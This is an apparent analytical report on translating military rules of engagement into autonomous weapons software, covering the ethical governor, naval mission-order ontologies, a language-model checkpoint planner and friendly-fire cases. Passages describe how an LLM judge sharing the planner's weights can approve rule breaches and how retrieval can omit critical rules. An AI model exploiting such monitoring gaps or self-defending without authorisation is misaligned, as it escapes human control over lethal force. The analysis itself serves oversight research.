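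Before the governor checks any constraint, the robot must have authorisation to use lethal force, there must be a military necessity, and a person must have accepted responsibility. The robot's perception system also gives each possible target a certainty of identification, λ, which must reach a threshold τ set before the mission. If λ is below τ, the robot may not attack, but it may move to get a better look.

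The governor then checks the prohibitions, and a single one that applies is enough to block the attack. If none applies, it looks for an obligation, and at least one must hold. Only then does it look for the least harmful way to carry out the attack. With f for the conditions of the active prohibitions and o for those of the obligations, an attack can go ahead only if

(λ ≥ τ) ∧ ¬(f₁ ∨ … ∨ fₙ) ∧ (o₁ ∨ … ∨ oₘ) ∧ (an option with tolerable harm exists).

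Prohibitions always override obligations, however urgent the mission. When the governor blocks an attack, it reports which constraint applied, and the robot continues its mission. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot calls friendly forces to take the target prisoner.

The design has no constraint type for permissions, although ROE often grant them. A rule that allows attacks on enemy convoys has to be stored in the short-term memory as "Enemy convoys must be engaged", the same change from permission to command that the U.S. Army made in its counter-drone manual. The governor never starts an attack itself, so in the governor this entry only permits attacks. But the simulated robot proposed an attack on every enemy it identified. With that controller, the robot attacks every convoy unless a prohibition or harm limit prevents it, and the commander can no longer choose to let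 one pass.

### The necessity table

The governor minimises harm by going through the available means and positions of attack. It discards any that would breach a prohibition, estimates the casualties and damage to buildings from the rest, and keeps the least harmful. The designers based this step on the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which requires attackers to try to reduce civilian deaths, as well as not intending them, and to accept the sacrifices this involves.

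The governor then compares the remaining harm with a table that links the military necessity of the target to the collateral damage it may tolerate:

| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage the governor tolerates |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High, the top category |

If the harm is too high for the target's row, the governor tries a less effective means of attack, and blocks the attack if no options remain.

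The Georgia Tech team described the values as purely hypothetical. Levels 3 and 4 have identical entries, so the distinction has no effect. At level 5 the table sets no limit on collateral damage, although the legal test of proportionality still applies to the most valuable target. The table does not specify how many deaths count as "low" or who assigns the level of necessity. The team described the targets in its simulations as having relatively low necessity, level 2, but later called the necessity of one of them moderate. Under the table, moving from level 2 to level 3 would allow medium as well as low collateral damage.

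### The cemetery and the hospital

In both published simulations, an uncrewed aircraft flies a set route and may attack enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside designated zones.

In one of them, the aircraft identifies a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery within such a zone, and the controller proposes an attack. The governor's evidence module records that the target is identified, inside the zone and near a cultural landmark. This triggers the prohibition in the example above, and the governor blocks the attack. The legal text in the constraint mentions historic monuments and buildings for religion, art, science and charity, but not cemeteries. The governor protects this one because somebody has classed it as a cultural landmark on the map.

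In the other simulation, the aircraft finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out attacking the convoy, and the rule that convoys must be engaged requires it. While searching for an attack position, the governor rejects one that would damage the hospital, which the law prohibits. It also avoids the apartment building, because the convoy's military necessity isn't high enough to justify so much harm. It finds a position that spares both buildings and lets the attack proceed, although the people in the taxi may die.

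The taxi's occupants are at risk because of an invented table entry. The search also covers only how and from where to attack, so it leaves out waiting for the convoy to drive on, which a pilot might well consider.

The simulations demonstrate that the program applies its checks in the intended order. They provide little evidence of how well it would protect civilians, because the team assumed the hardest part, accurate target discrimination with reliable measures of uncertainty. The team described this as a major assumption of the research and had not yet chosen a method for combining evidence about a target from several sources. If the perception system mistook mourners for soldiers in an open field, the governor would approve the attack even though every later check worked correctly.

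Arkin has since returned to the hospital scenario to test other systems. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, includes the law of war and the ROE in a graph of claims and evidence about a weapon system. Evaluators use the graph to score the system over many simulated variants of a mission. A score of 0 means that the proposed use is illegal, 1 means minimal legal compliance, and higher numbers mean improvements on that baseline. A military lawyer defines the baseline, which the engineers of 2009 had to invent. Optional letters record ethical abilities beyond the law, now including double intention, which was built into the governor. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funds the project, and the graph is still under development.

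### Orders that people write and software checks

Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020), of the Naval Postgraduate School, prefer to leave ethical reasoning to people. In *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, a report funded by the defence contractor Raytheon, they propose that commanders write mission orders that already respect the law and the ROE. Software then checks the orders for gaps and contradictions, and the robot carries them out.

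The group came to this view through experience with underwater robots. Phoenix, which it tested at sea in the mid-1990s, had a program in the captain's role that deduced its actions from rules and facts. It worked, but the researchers concluded that nobody could prove, in general, that such a program was correct for a given mission. Its successor, Aries, followed a fixed chart of steps, and they could check every possible outcome. Neither vehicle had ethical constraints, which the group began to add in the 2010s.

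In the current method, a mission is a chart of goals. Each goal can end in success, failure or exception, and the planner chooses the next step for each ending. An exception means that the robot is about to breach a constraint. For example, a vehicle searching for a lifeboat may be unable to continue without coming too close to another ship. The search hasn't failed, so the planner may want the vehicle to wait for instructions, whereas with a broken engine it would go home. Earlier charts allowed only success or failure, so both cases counted as failure.

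A chart without loops has a limited number of possible runs. The group simulated a version of its man-overboard mission that has eight phases with up to three outcomes each. That gives at most 3⁸ = 6,561 complete runs, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 2020 the group still listed this automated testing as future work. Many naval tasks need loops, such as a search that continues until the vehicle finds something, and the planner then has to add a time limit or another condition that ends the loop.

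A rule of engagement may enter the chart as a criterion for a goal's success, an authority granted in advance, a time-out after which a delegation ends, or a constraint such as a safe zone. Planners write the result in a structured command language, and software translates it into the Mission Execution Ontology. An ontology is a formal list of the kinds of things in a domain and the relationships they can have. The main kinds in this one are missions, goals, constraints, vehicles and their features. For example, a mission must start with exactly one goal, and a constraint on the whole mission applies to every goal in it.

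The most useful relationships connect the orders to a particular vehicle. A vehicle V can perform a mission M only if

for every goal G in M, V can execute G, and
for every constraint C on M, V can identify an impending breach of C.

If the orders forbid approaching a hospital ship and the vehicle cannot recognise one, the software rejects that combination of orders and vehicle before launch. This check would have caught many of the drone rules in the SLEEC trials, which referred to things the drone could not sense.

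A person still has to enter the claim that a vehicle can recognise a hospital ship, and the software treats it as true. In a later paper, *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022) explain that the ontology can prove that no run of a mission breaks its constraints. It doesn't contain what a constraint means or which conditions signal an impending breach, so developers and commanders have to describe these separately in text and diagrams. The proof also assumes that the robot understands its surroundings well enough to notice a breach coming, and that the mission plan has already settled any competing priorities.

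The ontology language treats a missing fact as unknown, not false. If a planner forgets to specify a starting goal, the software may infer that one exists instead of reporting an error. It may also infer that two entries with different names are the same thing. Brutzman and colleagues were exploring another language to avoid these problems.

The 2020 report applies the method to four naval scenarios of increasing difficulty. In one, a drone or uncrewed boat finds a sailor who has fallen overboard and stays close until rescuers arrive, though the crew can order it away if it gets in the way. In the lifeboat scenario, the robot works beyond the horizon with unreliable communications, so its orders have to specify in advance what to do when contact fails or fuel runs low.

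The other two involve lethal force. In one, pirates in small boats try to seize a merchant ship. The robot approaches and issues warnings. It may counterattack only after a person confirms who the boats belong to and orders the use of force. If ammunition runs low, the team has to decide whether the robot fights on or stays in reserve.

In the last scenario, an adversary makes a hospital ship appear to emit a warship's signals. Brutzman and colleagues compare two sets of orders. One lets the robots react directly to the signals, and they attack a protected ship, which is a war crime. The other requires them to check the ship's identity against other information and get human permission. They hold fire, report the threat and look for the real adversary. The comparison clearly shows the danger of a reflex response, but the outcomes follow from how the researchers drew the charts. The comparison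 also doesn't measure how often a human supervisor, shown the same false signals, would give permission.

The researchers tested the man-overboard mission furthest, running it in simulation and in an interactive version where a person reported how each goal ended. They wrote the other missions in the command language and laid them out in the simulator, but said that all missions still needed demonstrations of the complete method. Formal definitions of vehicles, their features and constraints also needed more work, as did field trials. On their main question, the researchers conclude that qualified robots can correctly follow human orders, but the evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that software can find faults in orders before anyone issues them.

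### Written rules given to a language model

Both designs need someone to translate the rules into logic or a chart, but a language model can take rules written as ordinary sentences. *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) simulates a military checkpoint with four gates, where a language model assigns drones, ground vehicles and robots to tasks.

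The rule file contains 30 rules, each about a sentence long: ten ROE, ten on workflow and ten on what each type of machine may do. One of the ROE, "Do not pursue individuals outside the checkpoint perimeter without authorization", is almost the same as the perimeter rule for the checkpoint vehicle. Six rules, all of them ROE, are labelled "Critical".

When a command or an alert arrives, a search program picks the three rules whose wording is most similar to it. The system puts these rules into a prompt with the command, each machine's current position and status, and instructions for formatting the answer. The language model returns a list of machines and actions. A "JudgeLLM", which is the same underlying model with a different prompt, checks the plan against the rules before any machine moves and afterwards checks whether the machines carried it out.

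The researchers tested four small open models on an ordinary workstation without a graphics processor, giving each the same ten commands. Gemma-2B succeeded on all ten, averaging 4.17 seconds from command to completion. Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on eight according to the judge, and on seven under a stricter standard that required every rule to be met. Qwen-2.5-7B was the slowest, averaging 6.79 seconds, and failed every command in three of the five categories, including the one that tested policy constraints.

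Ten successes in ten attempts are weak evidence of reliability. If the true success rate were 74%, a run of ten would happen about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The checkpoint vehicle's stopping test needed 300 runs to support a failure rate below 1%. None of the ten commands involved a pursuit, a suspected civilian or a request to use force, so several of the ROE were tested little or not at all. Solanki and colleagues also report a score of 0.95 for Gemma-2B on a measure of how accurately the system judged mission outcomes. A perfect record would score 1, so at least one judgement was wrong, which is hard to reconcile with 100% success.

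The judge's independence is also limited because it shares its learned weights with the planner. A model that misinterprets a rule when planning is likely to misinterpret it in the same way when checking. The judge may also accept a breach. When the researchers ordered the system to send everything to the east gate, some models complied and left other gates unguarded. The strict standard counted this as failure, but the judge could still accept it if monitoring as a whole continued. Such leniency may be acceptable for a scheduling preference, but not for an ROE prohibition.

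A delay of 4.17 seconds is short enough for assigning tasks but too long for control. At 6 metres per second, the checkpoint vehicle would travel 25 metres in that time, so its stop line would have to remain in the drive software regardless of the language model's output.

### Can the search miss a critical rule?

The search can miss critical rules, and some misses are unavoidable. The prompt has room for three rules and six are critical, so every prompt leaves out at least three critical rules. In the researchers' example, an unknown vehicle approaches the west gate. The search returns the inspection procedure, the rule on identifying strangers and the rule on restricted zones. Only the rule on identifying strangers is critical. The model doesn't receive the critical rule to default to defensive monitoring if intent is ambiguous, though an unknown vehicle is an obvious case for it.

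Wording makes this worse. The search combines a measure of how closely two texts resemble each other with Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of words they share by the number of different words in both:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The command "Send all assets to the east gate immediately" shares "all", "to" and "gate" with the rule that each gate must keep at least one asset. Together they contain 16 different words, so the rule scores 3/16, or about 0.19. The critical rule that operators cannot override safety or the ROE is exactly the one needed for this command, but it scores 0 because it has no word in common with the command. Rules about low batteries and poor communications score about 0.13 because they contain "assets" and "to". The other measure may change the final ranking, but neither measure uses the "Critical" label.

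The system might still refuse the command, because the fixed instructions in the example prompt also require the model to maintain gate coverage. A correct answer to this command therefore doesn't prove that the search worked.

*Beyond Factual Knowledge* (2026), a benchmark for rule retrieval, found the same difficulty. Keyword search and search by meaning both did worse when a question was worded differently from the rule it needed, and retrieving everything in a single step missed rules that interact. In the checkpoint file, for example, one rule demands an asset at each gate "at all times", while another allows a full redeployment if a confirmed threat requires it. A model given only one of these rules could not detect the conflict. In 2022, Brutzman and colleagues raised a similar doubt about robots that look up ethical principles by similarity, since nobody can guarantee that the search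 will find the right one.

*RIMRULE* (2026), a method for software agents that learn rules about using tools, offers one remedy. It always keeps certain general rules, filters the others by whether they apply to the tools at hand, then ranks the remaining ones by similarity. A checkpoint system could likewise include all six critical rules every time. With only 30 short rules, it could include the whole file, though the wait would be somewhat longer. A real force's norms run to hundreds of pages, so the system would need to search them.

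Having the rule in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on questions drawn from the law of war, the ROE and the US military's ethics regulation, and found critical gaps.

### A clause that needs three kinds of evidence

A system that always finds the right rule may still lack the information to apply it. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) give an example from medical evacuation, where aircraft flying under the protective medical marking must not carry anything outside their medical function.

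To decide whether an aircraft may cross the front line, a system must determine where the aircraft is and where it is going. It must also keep a record of whether the aircraft received the protective marking earlier and still has it, and read the cargo manifest, including the free text, where someone may have written that the load includes ammunition. Together, these facts mean that the aircraft is misusing a protected emblem, even if each is unremarkable alone.

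The ethical governor could not easily enforce this clause, because it rebuilds its evidence from scratch each cycle and its logic cannot refer to the past. A Naval Postgraduate School planner could set a cargo check as a goal before the crossing, but the ontology can't process a manifest. The checkpoint model could read the manifest, but its prompt describes the present state of the machines, not earlier events.

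Kekatos and colleagues deliberately do not check whether the misuse amounts to perfidy, the war crime of betraying an enemy's trust in legal protection. Perfidy depends on intent, which a monitor cannot establish, so their system refuses the crossing based only on the observable facts.

### What the makers had to add

The designs differ most in where they put the work of interpretation:

| Design | What it takes from the ROE | What its makers had to add |
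|---|---|---|
| Ethical governor | Prohibitions, and permissions rewritten as obligations | Logical conditions, certainty thresholds, harm estimates and the necessity table |
| Naval mission orders | Limits, authorities and time-outs that a planner builds into each mission | The chart of goals, a response to each impending breach, and claims about what the vehicle can recognise |
| Checkpoint language model | Rules as written sentences | A search method, a prompt, a fixed list of machines and commands, and a judge |

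The governor as built would ignore the perimeter rule because it only reviews lethal force. An engineer could add a matching prohibition, and would then have to write the code that decides when its terms are true. A naval planner would attach the perimeter as a constraint to the goal of following a person, and would have to choose what the vehicle does at the boundary, such as stopping and asking the guard commander. Of the three methods, only this one forces somebody to make that choice before the mission.

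The checkpoint system already has the rule in its file, but its makers added nothing to explain it. The model therefore has to interpret "pursue" each time, and nobody can inspect its definition in advance or be sure that it will use the same one tomorrow. The rule may not even reach the model, because the command "Follow the man who ran from the barrier" shares only the word "the" with it.

For prohibitions, the older methods are the safer basis, because a lawyer can read the condition or the chart and object to it. The language model is more useful for turning a loosely worded command into a proposed plan, which a separate program with fixed rules can then check. *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026) proposes a return to explicit encoding, in which ROE, targeting directives, the commander's intent and each mission plan would become executable clauses reviewed by a legal officer. For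 certain types of engagement, each designated officer would have a separate software lock, and the system could use force only if every lock allowed it. The legal officer would then review the kind of choice the Georgia Tech engineers made alone when they turned a ban on attacking cultural property into a ban on attacking anything near it.

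## Hostile intent, identification and other terms that need interpretation

A legal officer who finds "near a cultural landmark" in a program can get an engineer to say how many metres "near" means. Other terms in ROE can't be defined as a distance. For example, troops may often fire first at someone who shows hostile intent, but to apply that rule they have to judge what the person is about to do.

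US forces take their definitions of "hostile act" and "hostile intent" from the standing ROE that the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 2005. Just Security lists no later update, and *Hegseth's 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) still treats them as the main US reference on the subject. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property it has designated for protection. Hostile intent is the threat of an imminent use of force against any of them. Both terms also cover force, or the threat of it, that would impede the mission of US forces. "Imminent" need not mean immediate, and forces at any level may decide whether an attack is imminent from all the facts they know at the time.

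The Sanremo definitions are narrower than the US ones. Cole and colleagues define a hostile act as an attack and hostile intent as the threat of an imminent attack. Under the US definition, a crowd that shoves soldiers away from a gate they have orders to open commits a hostile act. A force using the Sanremo menu would probably treat the shoving as interference with the mission, for which there are separate rules. The members of a coalition therefore can't safely share one "hostile act" label in their software.

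Under the handbook, someone demonstrates hostile intent when there is a "reasonable belief" that an attack is imminent, and the threat must include both the capability and the intention to attack. Whether a belief is reasonable depends on what was known at the time, not on how things turned out, so a soldier who shoots an innocent driver may still have held a reasonable belief. A tester who only counts wrong shots can't tell whether a machine met this standard, so the test also has to record what evidence the machine had.

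Once a US authority has declared a force hostile, troops may attack its members without waiting for a hostile act or a sign of hostile intent. They then need to know who someone is. Positive identification is the degree of certainty about a target that the rules require before anyone engages it. The Sanremo menu specifies the method of identification but gives no percentage for certainty. Staff can require visual identification, or a chosen number or combination of means from a list that includes transponder replies, thermal imaging, intercepted signals and flight paths. A rule that requires two of these means does not specify how reliable each one must be.

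Training is supposed to teach soldiers how to fill such gaps, but they may not receive it. In the Washington Examiner's *Rules of engagement; or, ROE vs. Wait*, a columnist recalls that the Army trained his unit well in how to fire but hardly at all in when to fire. He received no briefing on the ROE, only a folded card with short definitions of hostile act and hostile intent.

### What a sensor can measure

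The Sanremo handbook lists examples of behaviour that may demonstrate hostile intent. Each has a part that a sensor can measure and a part that somebody, or some program, has to infer:

| Example of behaviour | What a sensor can measure | What remains to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Aiming a weapon | An object's shape and direction | That it is a weapon and its holder means to fire |
| Adopting an attack profile | Speed, height and heading | The purpose of the manoeuvre |
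| Closing within weapon range | Distance | Which weapon the other side carries and whether it would use it |
| Illuminating with radar | The beam's frequency and direction | Whether the operator is preparing to fire |
| Failing to respond to a warning | Silence and an unchanged course | Whether anyone heard and understood |

Cole and colleagues and the Joint Chiefs of Staff both warn that no checklist of indicators can settle whether intent is hostile. An engineer can still write requirements for the middle column. A requirement that a system "shall detect hostile intent" cannot be tested until somebody decides which combinations of measurements count as hostile intent, and in which circumstances.

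People also get the inferences wrong. CNA (2018) found that misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. In an area with daily attacks on coalition troops, someone mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons. Just after a firefight, a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a combatant. The girls were holding objects and the farmer was in a ditch, but the observers drew the wrong conclusions from what they saw.

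Even a correct measurement may not reach the person who needs it. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software accidents, the ship's Aegis combat system had accurate data showing that the aircraft was climbing, as an airliner would, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The display didn't show rate of climb, so operators had to calculate it themselves from altitudes taken at different times. An engineer at the contractor, who had used similar systems in Vietnam, had pushed unsuccessfully for a rate-of-climb indicator during development.

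When time allows, a force can test intent as well as observe it. The handbook suggests hailing, visual signals, barriers, or changing course to see whether the other side keeps to its attack profile. Machines can do all of this, and may wait longer than people would before acting. But a test is informative only if attackers and innocent people respond differently. For example, a deaf driver and a determined bomber may both ignore a loudspeaker.

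Some tests for hostile intent also look like attacks. The handbook lists pointing a targeting radar at another ship both as a possible sign of hostile intent and as a way to test for it. If two uncrewed ships followed this guidance literally, each could classify the other's test as evidence of an attack. A designer should therefore rank the tests by how threatening they look, and probably let a human commander decide whether to use the radar.

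### Self-defence for a platform with nobody aboard

Individual self-defence is a person's right to defend themselves, and in some cases others, against an actual or imminent attack. Mission ROE generally do not restrict this right, although some countries let commanders do so. Under US rules, commanders have a right and an obligation to defend their units, and they may limit how individual members defend themselves. In practice, the person under threat usually decides whether to act in self-defence, because nobody else has time to.

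An attack on an uncrewed vehicle may destroy property without endangering anyone, and the Sanremo menu has separate rules for defending a force's property. Staff can prohibit the use of force for this purpose, permit only non-deadly force, or permit deadly force. The handbook treats defence of property as self-defence only where the damage would endanger people. A vehicle carrying a wounded soldier would qualify, and so might a jammer that protects a convoy from roadside bombs, but an empty supply robot would not.

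The word "you" on a soldier's card is misleading when the card is used to write requirements for a robot. The US card in the *Washington Examiner* column grants the right to use deadly force in defence of "you", US forces, others whom the command designates, and mission-essential equipment. "You" means the soldier holding the card. If an engineer replaced it with "this vehicle", the robot could kill to protect itself even if its commander had not classed it as mission-essential.

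Corn's *Should the best offense ever be a good defense?* criticises the foundations of the US self-defence rules and treats service members as acting for the state rather than as independent individuals. On that view, soldiers and machines differ less, because a soldier's authority to fire in self-defence comes from the state, which could in principle delegate some of that authority to a machine. The state would still have to specify what the machine may defend and how much force it may use.

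Having no self to defend is also an advantage. Arkin, who led the work on the ethical governor, has long argued that robots could hold fire in cases where a frightened soldier would shoot. A force can require an uncrewed vehicle to wait until someone has fired at it, or even to be destroyed without firing back, which it could hardly ask of a person. This works less well for a platform that guards people, since waiting puts them at risk.

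### The same detector in two places

Suppose a camera system flags people as hostile. It finds 95% of those who are and wrongly flags 5% of those who are not. The ROE, let us say, require 90% certainty before anyone treats a flagged person as a target. Whether the system meets this requirement depends on where the force puts it:

| | Busy market | Village that most civilians have left |
|---|---|---|
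| People in view | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hostile people | 10 | 500 |
| Hostile people flagged | 9.5 | 475 |
| Others flagged | 49.5 | 25 |
| Share of flagged people who are hostile | 16% | 95% |

The machine is identical in both columns. In the market it flags about 59 people, of whom roughly 50 are harmless, simply because there are so many harmless people to be wrong about. If p is the share of people who are hostile, s the share of them that the system finds, and w the share of others that it wrongly flags, then the probability that a flagged person is hostile is

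ps / (ps + (1 − p)w).

At least 90% of the people this detector flags will be hostile only if at least 32% of the people in view are hostile. To meet the 90% requirement in the market, the system would have to cut false alarms from one in 20 harmless people to about one in 940.

Meeting a contract's requirement of "95% accuracy" therefore doesn't show that a system satisfies the ROE. The requirement must also include the expected mix of people, which someone has to supply for each place and keep up to date. The ethical governor's certainty threshold has the same weakness, because a certainty score that is right for one population may be badly wrong for another.

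Looking again helps if the errors are independent. In the market, about 78% of the people flagged twice would be hostile, and nearly 99% of those flagged three times, although requiring three flags would miss one hostile person in seven. But a sickle that looks like a rifle in one frame will probably look like one in the next. This supports the Sanremo option of requiring several different means of identification, since a thermal camera and a radio intercept are less likely to be wrong in the same way.

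The expected mix can also mislead people. The soldiers who saw the girls with sickles knew that attacks happened there every day. That knowledge was relevant, but it applied to the area as a whole and was a poor guide to the intent of a group of girls cutting grass.

### The argument from weapons control status

Weapons tight and weapons free set opposite defaults for an unidentified aircraft. If a system estimates that an approaching aircraft has a 30% chance of being hostile, a 30% chance of being friendly and a 40% chance of being civilian, it must hold fire under weapons tight because a 30% chance is not enough to identify the aircraft as hostile. Under weapons free, the aircraft is a permitted target because nobody has positively identified it as friendly. The weapons free status alone does not prevent the shot, though the duty of distinction ought to.

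The effect of a missing signal also depends on the weapons control status. If a friendly aircraft's transponder fails, the aircraft becomes an unknown, which is still protected under weapons tight but can be fired on under weapons free.

Will Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in The Blaze (2026) that these statuses already suffice to govern autonomous weapons. He points out that commanders don't approve every trigger pull by a human gunner. They exercise control by choosing a posture to suit the mission and the surroundings, and they could do the same for machines. In his view, the objection that a machine can't tell a fighter from a bystander matters only where the two are hard to tell apart, and there the commander can order weapons hold. For example, an autonomous system could operate under weapons tight or free against warships in a declared conflict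 zone in the Taiwan Strait, where there are few civilians, but under weapons hold in the middle of Tehran. He wants doctrine to reserve the most permissive settings for places where identification is easy.

The proposal uses vocabulary that commanders already know, and a named person decides each setting. It also fits the arithmetic of the two places, since it varies the permission with the surroundings. But the statuses don't specify how certain "identified as hostile" has to be, so somebody still has to choose a threshold. Weapons hold is also less safe than it sounds. Thibeau describes it as requiring a human to authorise each engagement, but the Army definition he gives allows a unit to fire in self-defence without any order. Nobody has settled how that exception should apply to a machine.

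His argument also assumes that the commander knows the setting and that it doesn't change. In the strait, he writes, every warship "of a certain signature" would count as hostile. An enemy could fake that signature, as in the Naval Postgraduate School's hospital-ship scenario.

Recent friendly-fire losses suggest that open sky and water can quickly become confusing. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea as jets returned to their carrier, while the carrier's group was under missile and drone attack. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that the Navy's investigation blamed poor joint training and a lack of cohesion across the group, among other things. Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered* reports that in March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly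 shot down three US F-15Es during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. On 4 December 2026 a US F-16 pilot had to eject near the Strait of Hormuz because of what Central Command called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

These losses count against the idea that identification is nearly trivial away from cities. Friendly jets return through the same airspace as enemy drones, and the mix can change within minutes. A commander can change the status to match, but only if the commander notices and the message gets through. None of these cases shows that an autonomous system would have done worse than the crews involved, and Thibeau could reply that he was writing about ships, which are bigger and slower than jets.

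### The Patriot losses of 2003

The Patriot is a highly automated US air defence system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Early on 23 March 2003, local time, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, and killed both men aboard.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains how it happened. The battery was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. It appeared to be flying straight at the crew. The system sent a coded identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically, and received no reply. The track now met every criterion for a hostile missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

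The criteria described a flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Their designers had based them on the many types of anti-radiation missile in use around the world, so they were very broad, and a Tornado coming in to land matched them. The RAF board of inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Good traceability might have exposed the problem, because a reviewer could have asked which Iraqi missile each criterion was meant to identify.

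The criteria also counted a missing IFF reply as evidence of an enemy missile. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery could send encrypted queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft were using. A missing reply could therefore result from a fault on a friendly aircraft or missing codes at the battery, as well as from an enemy missile. The battery crew also couldn't see the wider air picture, because their main communications equipment was still on the way from the United States and they reached their headquarters by a radio relay through a neighbouring battery.

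The crew had followed their ROE, so a test of whether operators obeyed the rules would have passed them. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and without negligence, and attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. The British board also listed the ROE themselves as a contributory factor, because they weren't robust enough to stop a crew from engaging a misclassified friendly aircraft. Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, stressed that no single cause was to blame.

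Patriot missiles shot down a second friendly aircraft on 2 April, a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Two batteries had mistaken his jet for an incoming Iraqi missile, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. This time the investigation also found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. In a third incident, a US F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to his aircraft, but caused no casualties.

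The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed all three incidents. It judged Patriot a substantial success against ballistic missiles because the batteries engaged all nine that threatened the areas they defended. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the campaign, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. The two wrong firings amount to about one per 20,000 flights. But two of the 11 targets in these figures were friendly, so only 82% were hostile. To reach 90%, the batteries could have made only one mistake in the whole campaign.

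The board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation, with operators trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks but not the conditions in Iraq. According to *Not by widgets alone* in Armed Forces Journal, the general who commissioned an Army Research Laboratory review also worried about "unwarranted trust in automation". The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control. More control would help if the operators also had better information, but a person with a minute to decide and no wider air picture can do little more than approve the computer's classification.

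The British inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. The battery's crew couldn't know that, and if the missile had been real, waiting might have killed them. If nobody were at the battery, a designer could require it to hold fire for longer and risk losing a radar, though this would also endanger the troops who relied on that radar for protection.

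### A Ranger platoon in Khowst

Few criteria in ground combat are as definite as a flight profile, and some soldiers conclude that people must keep making the lethal decisions there. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues this from his own mistake. In August 2009, his US Army Ranger platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers, looking through high-powered scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

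He writes that a system that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, and that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. But he argues that even with more data they can't replace human judgement in close combat, because computers match patterns in pixels while soldiers infer intent from context and social cues.

His evidence supports the first half of that position better than the second. The platoon had experienced people, good optics and context, and still got it wrong. The snipers and gunners could see movement, but they inferred that it was hostile. Three sources agreed, but they may not have been independent, since each report made the next one easier to believe, and men who have just heard that the enemy is closing in are likely to read any movement as the enemy's.

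CNA's figures suggest that such errors aren't rare. Friendly fire caused 17% of US casualties in the major combat phase of the 2003 Iraq war, and CNA concludes that keeping a human in the loop for each trigger pull won't eliminate the risk to civilians. A requirement for "human judgement" therefore needs as much detail as any other, though none of this shows that a machine would do better on that ridge. The requirement could specify, for instance, that two reports count as separate confirmation only if the second observer hasn't yet heard the first report.

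### Schieman's three difficulties

In *LAWS and the Law*, Schieman (2024), a philosopher at the US Military Academy, argues against delegation on the grounds that following the laws of war is harder than it looks, because people do it without noticing how.

One difficulty is that rules come in many kinds. A computer command such as "if the value is 1, write 0" is completely concrete, while a moral rule such as "treat people with respect" is so abstract that it covers countless situations without naming any. Laws fall in between, and may permit, forbid or oblige. A soldier can tell that a parent's order differs from a rule of chess without being able to explain how, but an engineer has to represent the difference explicitly.

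The meaning of a term can also change with context. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, obliges forces at sea and in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. What this duty requires depends on the meaning of "reasonable", and Schieman cites research that in everyday use the word refers to social norms and context, which vary between communities. He compares this with telling his son not to hit people, by which he means something closer to "never hit anyone unless they are hurting you". He finds that even this version leaves out exceptions he would struggle to list.

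The last difficulty is that nobody applies a rule on its own. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that carry a red cross or red crescent. In counter-insurgency campaigns, ROE have often allowed troops to attack unmarked vehicles that appeared to be collecting the wounded, because fighters also used them to recover weapons and intelligence. The purpose of the protection seemingly covered those vehicles, even though its wording didn't. A soldier has to weigh rules from different levels of authority against one another and against past cases. Schieman calls this the global reasoning problem.

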